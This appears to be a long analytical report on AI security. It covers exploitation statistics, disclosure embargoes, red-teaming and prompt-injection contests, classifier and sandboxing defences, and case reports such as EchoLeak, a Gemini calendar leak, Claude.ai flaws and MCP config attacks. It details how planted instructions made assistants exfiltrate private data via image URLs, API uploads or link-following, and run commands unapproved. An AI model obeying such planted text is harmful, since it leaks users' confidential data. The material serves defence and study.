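Vulnerabilities that AI helped to find are different from vulnerabilities in AI products, though people often confuse them. An AI tool may find a flaw in Windows, for example. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck report (Garrity, 2026), covers both. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent. Of the 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited ones between January and June, 28 were in AI products. The longer version, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), lists the agent program OpenClaw in both groups.

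Garrity compares the 1.3 percent rate for AI-found vulnerabilities with an overall rate of 1.4 percent and concludes that AI-found ones aren't inherently more likely to be exploited. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the overall rate is all 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities, many of them years old, divided by the CVEs published in the same six months, which must have numbered about 35,000. Only about 200 of those CVEs, or roughly 0.6 percent, were exploited within 31 days of publication. AI-found vulnerabilities might therefore be exploited more often than others of the same age, but 14 cases are too few to tell. Their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.2 percent.

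VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities includes 28 in AI products, or 5.7 percent of the total, and 163 in content management systems, which run websites. AI products had a slightly smaller share of CVEs in 2025, 4.42 percent, although the two counts use different rules. The AI products on the list include Langflow, Ollama and MLflow, which customers install on their own machines. In attacks on Langflow, intruders stole passwords and other credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

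Garrity says such attacks increased but gives no earlier number. An increase would fit the idea that criminals take an interest in products as they spread. We can't tell from VulnCheck's list whether this is also happening to hosted assistants, because stealing invoices with a planted email, for example, usually wouldn't result in a CVE.

The median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But VulnCheck's breakdown suggests that attackers didn't speed up much in the first weeks after publication. Vulnerabilities exploited within 31 days of publication, or before it, made up about 38 percent of the list in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. The share of vulnerabilities more than two years old fell from about 26 to 19 percent, which lowers the median even if attackers exploit new vulnerabilities no sooner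 than before.

Lbath and colleagues found no clear acceleration either. Among vulnerabilities added to CISA's catalog within 90 days of publication, the median time to listing stayed between 2 and 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 30, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The other two studies strongly support this for discovery. For exploitation, the answer depends on which list a researcher uses and whether it includes old vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues add that attackers may be using AI in ways that the catalogs don't capture.

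### Duplicate finds, fast exploits and invented flaws

AI-assisted searching probably makes it more common for someone else to find a vulnerability during its disclosure embargo, whether or not the product contains AI. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7 percent of privately held vulnerabilities each year, which implies about 1.4 percent during a 90-day embargo. People who search the same code with the same model are likely to find the same flaws, so the old estimate may now be much too low.

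The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let customers of an online store buy things for nothing. The vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case, a researcher had agreed to a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw, but others independently found the same kind of flaw and published it within hours, before any Linux distributor had a patch ready. Anand picked these few cases to make a point, so they can't be used to estimate how common duplicate discoveries are.

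Attackers can also identify the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the code before and after it. Anand used a language model to turn a patch for React, a popular web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. He says this used to take experts days. Lbath and colleagues describe similar demonstrations with web browsers. But public exploit code took longer to appear in 2026, with a median of 5 days after the CVE record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

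VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for vulnerabilities from 2025 and linked much of the growth in the number of exploits to AI-generated code. Some of that code was misleading or didn't work.

Another reason to distrust a rising count of vulnerabilities is that some are invented. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security firm JFrog found that 54 of 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository were made up by AI. The fake entries included supposedly critical flaws in the database program SQLite, and they reached the US government's vulnerability database.

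Report quality varies greatly between projects. According to Lbath and colleagues, about 5 percent of 2025 reports to curl, a program for transferring files, were confirmed, compared with 97 percent for the encryption library wolfSSL. By 2026, curl's maintainer described a high volume of good reports. Unlike bad reports, good ones also require someone to repair the flaws. Two bounty programs now require proof with each report, which should reduce the number of invented reports, but nobody has measured the effect.

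### How long an embargo should last

Anand thinks the usual 90-day deadline is too long. He wants vendors to treat critical flaws as emergencies as soon as a report arrives, and researchers to insist on shorter deadlines. He argues that if ten honest people have found a flaw, others have probably found it and kept quiet.

By contrast, OpenAI said in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it would set no default deadline for disclosing the flaws it finds in other companies' and volunteers' software, because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that might take longer to repair. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company will usually publish only with the consent of whoever maintains the software. Exceptions include cases where there is credible evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw, the recipient of the report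 doesn't respond or act diligently, or the law requires disclosure.

Repair times offer some support for OpenAI's position. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors, gives vendors 120 days to fix them. In Lbath and colleagues' sample, the median repair time for its reports was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. With a 90-day deadline, more than half of these flaws would have become public before they were fixed. But vendors may be taking that long because they can, in which case a shorter deadline would make them faster. Google's Chrome team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, and in 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder.

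A stated deadline makes little difference if nobody enforces it, but it does let outsiders see when findings are overdue. Garrity reports that more than 150 of Anthropic's AI-assisted findings remained unpublished after the deadline in the company's own policy. Outsiders could not identify overdue findings under OpenAI's policy. Garrity also counted only 27 patches among Anthropic's 1,611 findings by July 21, 2026, but this count is probably too low, because Anthropic had stopped updating the public ledger and 126 findings already had published CVEs.

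*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI proposed in October 2026 after two months of work on two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. A security company had found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. Under the plan, maintainers would first confirm a flaw and test a fix, then warn organizations that need time to prepare. They would reconsider the timing if attackers used the flaw, details leaked, or repairs stalled. OpenAI has not settled how much time organizations should get to prepare, and it asked researchers and maintainers for their views.

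One deadline is unlikely to suit every AI product. The company that sells the email assistant can add an approval step for all its customers in a day, so 90 days of secrecy would mostly protect the company. Two volunteers who maintain an MCP server may need longer, and their users then have to install the fix. In both cases, whoever receives the reports could tell each researcher how many others have found the same flaw, as the online store told Anand. They could then shorten the embargo as that number grows.

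## Experiments on finding flaws and hardening systems

A vendor that adds an approval step to its email assistant still has to find out whether the step works and how many similar flaws remain. Researchers can run the same attacks on a product with and without a protection and count how many succeed. Such experiments are more useful than CVE counts, which don't help much with either question because they go up when more people search for flaws.

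### Who looks for flaws, and what they miss

Some vendors start by having their own staff look for flaws. In 2018 Microsoft set up an AI red team, a group that attacks the company's own products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 of its operations, which had covered over 100 products by October 2024. The team first asks what harm an attacker could cause and then looks for ways to cause it. It tests whole products as well as models, so it also finds ordinary software flaws. In a video-processing product, for example, it found an outdated component through which an attacker could have reached internal systems. Testing the model alone would have missed the component, which the developers then updated and cut off from the network.

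An internal team can test before launch and knows how the product works, but outsiders learn only what the company publishes. Microsoft's account of its red teaming gives eight lessons and five case studies, so it explains the team's methods much better than its results. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed the practice and found significant questions about what "red teaming" means. They warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater." If a vendor says it has red-teamed its assistant, a buyer should ask who did it and for how long.

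Outside testers don't share a company's assumptions. Anthropic invited 405 of them to attack an early version of its constitutional classifiers, which block requests and answers about weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten dangerous questions. One report seemed to show a completely successful attack. The classifier had worked, but the software around it had kept sending the answer, up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words), after the classifier flagged it.

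Paid testers also tend to do what earns the reward. The most successful reports mostly exploited how Anthropic graded answers rather than weaknesses in the classifiers. Testers earned the full reward for an answer with half the detail an unrestricted model would give, so they had little reason to keep looking for a more complete one, as a criminal who needed the whole answer would.

Competitions attract many more attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. The testing company Gray Swan ran it with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several developers. Participants wrote text to plant in an email, file or web page that an AI agent would read during one of 41 simulated tasks. They didn't know which model they were attacking. In most tasks, an attempt counted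 as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3 percent) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept pace with attempts throughout the contest, so participants didn't seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

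As with the invoice trick, repeated tries make even a low success rate dangerous. If an attack succeeds 1 percent of the time, 100 independent tries all fail with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5 percent, that chance would be about 39 percent. But real tries are rarely independent. In 24 of the 37 tasks in the main rounds, nobody got past Claude Opus 4.5, so further tries by the same people might have achieved little on those tasks.

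The contest's percentages don't predict how often criminals will succeed. Participants had a large advantage because they could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they had only one chance to influence each conversation, while a real attacker might send several emails. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate effect on the results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier contest with 22 models, warns that the success rate of attacks on one model may look too high because that model joined late, presumably after participants had practiced on the others. And since participants attack simulated tasks, they can't discover that a real email assistant lacks its mailbox check.

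Automated attackers are programs that write, send and score attacks. Microsoft built one called PyRIT, which its team uses to try more of the possible attacks and to repeat each one enough times to estimate its success rate. An analyst needs this repetition to check a report of an invoice trick that succeeds 2 times in 100. But programs are unreliable at scoring specialized answers, such as those about medicine, so Microsoft asks experts to assess them. People also have to decide which harms to look for.

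In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker to test ten defenses against prompt injection on five models. Their results support the warning that defenses tested only on fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt.

The same tests showed that vague requests are more dangerous, a pattern that would be hard to see in individual reports. On GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a standard attack succeeded 87.5 percent of the time when the user had told the agent to follow instructions in outside text, for example by asking it to complete everything on an online to-do list. When the user had named the action, the attack succeeded 43.3 or 63.9 percent of the time, depending on whether the agent still had to look up details such as an amount. A customer who asks the email assistant to "deal with" the morning's mail therefore probably takes a bigger risk than one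 who asks it to find an invoice.

### Training the model

Developers harden AI products in three main ways, and the first is to train the model itself. They show it many harmful requests paired with suitable refusals and adjust it until it responds similarly. They can also train it to rank instructions by source, so that the customer's request outweighs a line in a stranger's email. Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models for safety in repeated rounds, in which red teamers attacked each version and developers corrected the failures that the attacks exposed. Training adds little or no computing to each answer, although retraining a large model is expensive.

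Sharma and colleagues' experiments suggest that refusal training does little to stop people determined to get around it. When they ran a sample of their testers' prompts on several systems, an unrestricted model gave harmful answers about 16 percent of the time and a model with refusal training about 14 percent. The unrestricted model's rate is low, probably because the testers had changed the questions so much that the answers were often harmless. A second test used only jailbreak attempts that worked on an unrestricted model, and 86 percent of them also worked on one with refusal training.

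In both tests, training stopped only about one in seven or eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. These were harsh tests, because people had designed the prompts to get past refusals. Training presumably does much better against someone who just asks for a fraudulent letter. The experiments also don't show how much training itself reduces a model's usefulness, because the refusal rates that Sharma and colleagues report measure the effect of adding classifiers to a trained model.

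The evidence on ranking instructions by source is thinner. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares several defenses on new prompt injection cases. Attacks succeeded 17.5 percent of the time against both an undefended agent and SecAlign 70B, a Meta model trained to ignore instructions in the data it reads. All the reported percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests only about 40 cases, so 17.5 percent is probably seven successful attacks. The undefended agent also ran on a different model, a recent one that may have had similar training.

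### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. To build theirs, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution," a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. They used a language model to generate sample requests and answers for each subject, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks the customer's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

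The version that outside testers attacked for more than 3,000 hours held up well. None of the 113 reports they submitted described an attack that drew answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But this version also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of 5,000 sampled real conversations, and increased computing by 23.7 percent. A similar version that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. In early 2025 Anthropic therefore had one version that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack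 and another that was practical enough to use, but it hadn't shown that a single version met both standards.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that came much closer. Its classifier reads each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. To save computing, the final system first uses a probe, a small calculation on the internal signals the model already produces while writing. The probe takes almost no computing to run and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines both scores to decide whether to block the answer.

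Red teamers attacked four systems in turn. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk flaw if it got the system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model gave.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
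| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (final system) | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the first system added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 test, the final one would add less than 1 percent. The improvement in security is less certain than this saving because testers found so few flaws. If the final system were no more secure than the first, testers would have found about 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. But a bounty program can make a system look stronger than it is. Participants in the program for the third system failed to find a universal jailbreak that matched an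 unrestricted model. Experts outside the program later found universal jailbreaks for that system, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

The claimed reduction in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but they measured a rate of 0.073 percent for the older design themselves. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it.

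Small error rates matter because nearly all requests are harmless. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of a million harmless requests blocks 5,000 of them. Suppose another 100 requests are truly dangerous (an invented figure) and the classifier catches 95. Then about 98 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless. At an error rate of 0.05 percent, it would block 500 harmless requests, which is much easier for a vendor to defend. But the wrongly blocked requests may not be spread evenly among customers, since a chemistry teacher is more likely to be blocked than someone planning a holiday.

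Classifiers can also look for planted instructions in emails and web pages, but those that researchers have tested are weaker and often reduce usefulness more. Ma and colleagues found that one such classifier, PIGuard, still let 28 percent of their automated attacks succeed on GPT-4o-mini. With PIGuard or a similar filter, agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters removed text that the agents needed. In *The Devil is in the Context*, two filters each allowed 7.5 percent of attacks, but agents completed 40 percent of their tasks with one and 90 percent with the other. A vendor therefore has to measure both attack success and task completion before choosing a filter.

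### Limiting what an agent can do

The third way to harden a product is to design the program around the model so that a hijacked model can do little harm. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works:

1. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program with the steps needed to carry it out.
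2. A second model extracts information from untrusted text, such as emails. It can't use any tools or change the steps.
3. An ordinary program runs the steps and attaches labels to each piece of information that record what the agent may do with it.
4. Before each action, this program checks the labels against fixed rules.

If a customer asks the email assistant for a summary, the steps are to fetch the mail, summarize it and show the result. None of these steps sends anything, so an instruction planted in an email can't make the assistant forward invoices. If the customer asks it to send an invoice to an address given in an email, the steps do include sending. The rules then determine whether the assistant can use an address from an untrusted message or needs the customer's approval.

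In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Microsoft researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a related design called FIDES. They used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attackers' instructions. FIDES carried out none when it enforced its rules. Without the rules it carried out 21, about as many as an agent that only removed unneeded tools before starting.

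The ordinary agent also carried out no attacks once it had to obey the rules, so the rules alone were enough for security in this test. FIDES was meant to recover some of the usefulness lost by imposing them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
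| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent that also obeys the rules. In a simple average of the four rows, the unprotected agent completes 84 percent of tasks, the same agent with rules completes 42 percent, and FIDES completes 50 percent. A company that switched from an unprotected agent to FIDES would lose about two-fifths of the tasks it could complete before. A better model reduces the loss. On travel tasks, FIDES completed 68 percent with OpenAI's o1 and 41 percent with GPT-4o.

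Some of the loss is intentional. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules exist to prevent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes the same point about designs like CaMeL, which can't plan a task if the steps are in the untrusted text. FIDES can partly get around this by having a separate model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, and passing only the answer to the agent. One word can hardly carry an attacker's instructions, so the agent can then safely decide whether to create a calendar entry.

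Other researchers have found similar results for CaMeL. Ma and colleagues judged it the most effective of their ten defenses overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced usefulness the most. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its rules switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. In *The Devil is in the Context*, only 2.5 percent of attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks. The better of the two filters allowed 7.5 percent of attacks and completed 90 percent of tasks. If there were about 40 cases, CaMeL allowed one attack and the filter allowed three, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in usefulness is far too large to be chance.

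Restrictive designs also take work to set up, because someone has to label the data and write the rules. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers had to document in advance what each tool returns, too, because CaMeL writes its program before it has any results. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for an assistant with a dozen tools, but less so for one that lets customers connect any tool.

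Newer designs may lose less usefulness. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, their automated attacks succeeded 52.4 percent of the time with no defense and 7.7 percent with Progent, which limits an agent to actions that fit the user's request. Progent reduced usefulness by at most 7 percentage points. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports almost perfect security with no loss of usefulness for RANDORI, a result that other researchers should try to repeat. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against its design, CoDA, even when attackers adapted, but the researchers had given it ideal rules for each task, and a company writing its own would probably make mistakes.

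A simpler restriction is to ask the customer to approve each risky action. Costa and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests tire of them and may approve without reading. The email assistant would therefore do better to ask only when the recipient's address comes from an untrusted message, rather than for every email.

### Do newer models resist better?

The best way to find out whether newer models are more secure is to run the same attacks on an old model and its successor. After their contest, Dziemian and colleagues retried 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the contest and two others. The attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

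The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model because some of the attacks were chosen because they had worked against it. The researchers took at most nine attacks per task from each model, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked again, excluding them lowers the older model's rate only to about 36 percent. That is still about twice the newer model's rate, so most of the improvement looks real.

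This is an improvement only against old attacks. Nobody in the contest could attack Gemini 3 Pro directly, and people who could might find new weaknesses. In *The Devil is in the Context*, every agent tested, including the undefended one, resisted all the attacks selected from an older collection, which the researchers attribute to the recent model they used. New attacks still succeeded 17.5 percent of the time.

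More capable models aren't always more secure. Across the models in the contest, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between scores on a difficult science test and resistance to attack, and that link could have been due to chance. How a developer trained its models seemed to matter more. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the larger Phi-3 models followed instructions better, which may make a model easier to jailbreak. A vendor that replaces the model in its assistant should therefore repeat its security tests, even if the new model is better at everything else.

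Dziemian and colleagues also found that the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against the others between 44 and 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. A report of a flaw in a very secure assistant is therefore especially valuable to competing developers. The organizers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full collection to government institutes in the UK and US.

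### Can anyone cure prompt injection?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that prompt injection can be prevented as completely as SQL injection. In SQL injection, text that someone types into a web form acts as a command to a database. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts what comes next in whatever text it is given.

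He therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Training a model to favor the user's instructions, or marking which text is data, makes attacks less likely to work but doesn't rule them out. He advises companies to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to limit the damage an attack can do. As a rule of thumb, he says a model reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the company would give that stranger. He also recommends logging what the system does, since failed tool calls may expose an attacker who is still refining an attack. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

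Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect prompt injection to become like buffer overflows, the kind of error that the Code Red worm exploited, which still exist but which several layers of defense now largely contain. Yet they also tell developers to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output, so the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. David C points out a weakness in the comparison with buffer overflows, which is that the remedies for those also work by keeping data and instructions apart, and nobody knows how to do that inside a language model.

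CaMeL and FIDES separate trusted instructions from untrusted data outside the model. The model that reads a stranger's email is as easy to fool as before, but it can't choose the next action. When the user's request already determines the steps, as in summarizing email, this nearly eliminates hijacked actions. Planted text can still make the summary wrong, because a model still has to read it. No set of rules can fully protect a user who wants the assistant to do whatever an incoming email asks, because the stranger's instructions are then part of the task.

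So David C seems right about models, while the experiments show real progress in hardening products. How much that progress helps depends on what people want agents for. An assistant that finds invoices and drafts replies loses little under strict rules, but one that carries out tasks from a customer's inbox may lose the feature it was bought for. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, and safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies are repeating this pattern by building generative AI into most applications before securing it.

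## Case reports from discovery to repair

Researchers have hijacked AI products for email, calendars and programming that customers were already using. Enough is public about five cases from 2025 and 2026 to trace each flaw from the design choice behind it to the vendor's response. One vendor released a repair within days, another took five months, and a third judged that no repair was needed.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

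Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. When someone asks about parental leave, for example, it searches their mailbox, files and Teams chats and gives the most relevant passages to a language model. Microsoft let it use email from outside the company, so anyone who could email an employee could get text into the model's input alongside the company's confidential files.

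Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the resulting attack. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions for the model to take the most sensitive information it could see and add it to the web address of an image. When Copilot displayed its answer, the employee's browser tried to load the image and so sent the information to the attacker. "Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. But they had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, so Aim filled the message with headings on common subjects such as leave and other personnel matters.

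Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind, and Aim had to get past four protections:

- A classifier looked for planted instructions, but Aim worded the email as advice to the employee and never mentioned AI.
- A filter removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch content from any other address.
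- Copilot normally names its sources, but the email told it not to, supposedly for compliance reasons.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and needed five months in all. Counting from the last day of January, the embargo lasted at least 131 days. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, said this was very long, partly because the flaw was new and Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as Ravia's report, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. An attack that needed no click was a real advance, but the earlier attacks had given Microsoft some warning about the rest.

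Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 on June 11, 2025, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to the copy of its advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw, customers did not need to take any action, and nobody had exploited it. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also reports no real attacks.

Microsoft seems to have closed the routes that Aim reported, but similar leaks followed. In October 2025 it published another CVE for a Copilot leak (GCVE, 2025), and it published at least two more in 2026. The description in Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* is almost identical to EchoLeak's. According to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, customers again don't need to do anything. These notices don't specify whether a stranger's email was involved again.

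A leak in Copilot Cowork, a related agent, is better documented. Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes how the agent could message the user's own inbox without approval, and how images in those messages could carry data out. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix would require separating trusted instructions from untrusted data, as CaMeL and FIDES try to do. Aim sells protection against such attacks and gains if customers believe the danger remains, but the later Cowork leak supports Gruss's view.

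### The Gemini calendar invitation

According to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), Google's Gemini assistant answers questions about a user's schedule by reading the titles, descriptions, attendees and times of events in Google Calendar. A stranger can write an event description and send it to the user in an invitation. Gemini could also create events, so it had a way to pass on what it had read.

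The Hacker News (2026) reports that Liad Eliyahu, head of research at Miggo Security, found the flaw. Miggo hid instructions in an invitation, and they did nothing until the user asked Gemini about their schedule. Gemini then summarized the user's private meetings and put the summary in a new calendar event. Eliyahu said the attack needed no direct user interaction, but as with EchoLeak, the user still had to ask the assistant something. The stolen data moved into the new event without leaving Google's service, so a filter on outside links and images, like Microsoft's, would not have helped.

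Google had mitigated the flaw by January 19, 2026, when Miggo published its report. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports that Google added new protections after Miggo reported the flaw. It is unclear how long the fix took, and Google seems to have published neither a CVE nor an advisory.

Without an advisory, outsiders can't judge how much the repair covers. Google may have trained a filter to detect Miggo's wording, in which case a reworded invitation might still work. If Gemini now requires the user's approval before it creates an event, the attack would fail however it was worded, at least when the user reads the approval request.

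### Three flaws in Claude.ai

Claude.ai is Anthropic's chatbot. It can search a user's past conversations and run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can contact only a few approved addresses. In March 2026, the security company Oasis described an attack that combined three flaws. Luz (2026), in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, traces each to a feature that saves someone a step:

- **Prefilled prompts.** A web link can open a new chat with a question already typed. Oasis found that the link could also carry text that Claude received but the user couldn't see before sending it.
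- **Access to Anthropic's own services.** Code in the sandbox could contact Anthropic's programming interface. An attacker who included their own account key in the hidden text could have Claude upload a past conversation to the attacker's account.
- **Redirects.** A link on claude.com could send visitors to any other website. Google requires an ad's displayed address to match its link, so an attacker could buy a search ad that showed claude.com but led to the prepared chat.

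A person who searched for Claude, clicked the ad and sent the prefilled question could have a private conversation stolen. The hidden text became visible once they sent it, but Claude might already have begun the upload by then.

When Oasis published on March 18, Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text flaw but not the other two. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a shorter account that Oasis updated on May 27, still described those two as "being addressed," though Oasis may have updated the page without revising that sentence. None of the three flaws seems to have a CVE.

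Johann Rehberger had already reported the upload route to Anthropic on October 25, 2025, and Embrace the Red's *Claude Pirate* gives his account. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic first classed the attack as a model safety issue and accepted it as a vulnerability only after Rehberger published it. On October 30, Anthropic told him that closing the report had been a process mistake.

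In January 2026 PromptArmor used the same route to take files through Claude Cowork, an agent that works with folders on the user's computer. PromptArmor published the attack because Anthropic had acknowledged the risk but left it to users to avoid, while encouraging them to let Cowork organize their desktops. Oasis described the route again in March, 144 days after Rehberger's report.

The model's inability to tell instructions from data probably doesn't explain that delay, because Rehberger had suggested an ordinary software fix: let the sandbox contact Anthropic only through the logged-in user's account. An attacker could still fool Claude, but Claude could upload the conversation only to that user's storage. There may be a good reason for the delay, such as customers whose code needs to use a different account.

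Willison describes a later leak that Anthropic closed more thoroughly. To stop Claude from putting private data into web addresses, Anthropic had let it open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul, a researcher, built a website with a link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links in order. By July 2026 Anthropic had stopped Claude from following links on pages it had opened. This removed a useful ability but blocked the route however an attacker words the request.

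### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

Some of the tools that assistants reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) run on the user's computer. The assistant's software starts them by running a command listed in a configuration file. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that this design is a critical vulnerability. Anthropic's official kits for building MCP software don't check what the command does, so anyone who can change it can run any program they choose.

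TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes an attack on Windsurf, a coding assistant. A developer visits a website that contains hidden instructions. Windsurf reads them, adds a harmful command to its own configuration file and runs it, without asking the developer.

OX's headline figures probably overstate the danger. One project can download the same kit many times, so 150 million downloads could come from far fewer users. Many of those users may never let untrusted text into their configuration files.

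Anthropic, Microsoft and LangChain, which makes a framework for building AI agents, all replied that the behavior was intended. According to TechTalks, they mainly argued that a universal standard shouldn't restrict which programs developers can start. They have a point, since many programming tools run commands from configuration files, and an attacker who can edit those files has usually broken in already. But an assistant that reads web pages and edits its own configuration lets any website it reads edit those files too. On this reading, the vulnerability in the example was Windsurf's, because it ran the new command without approval.

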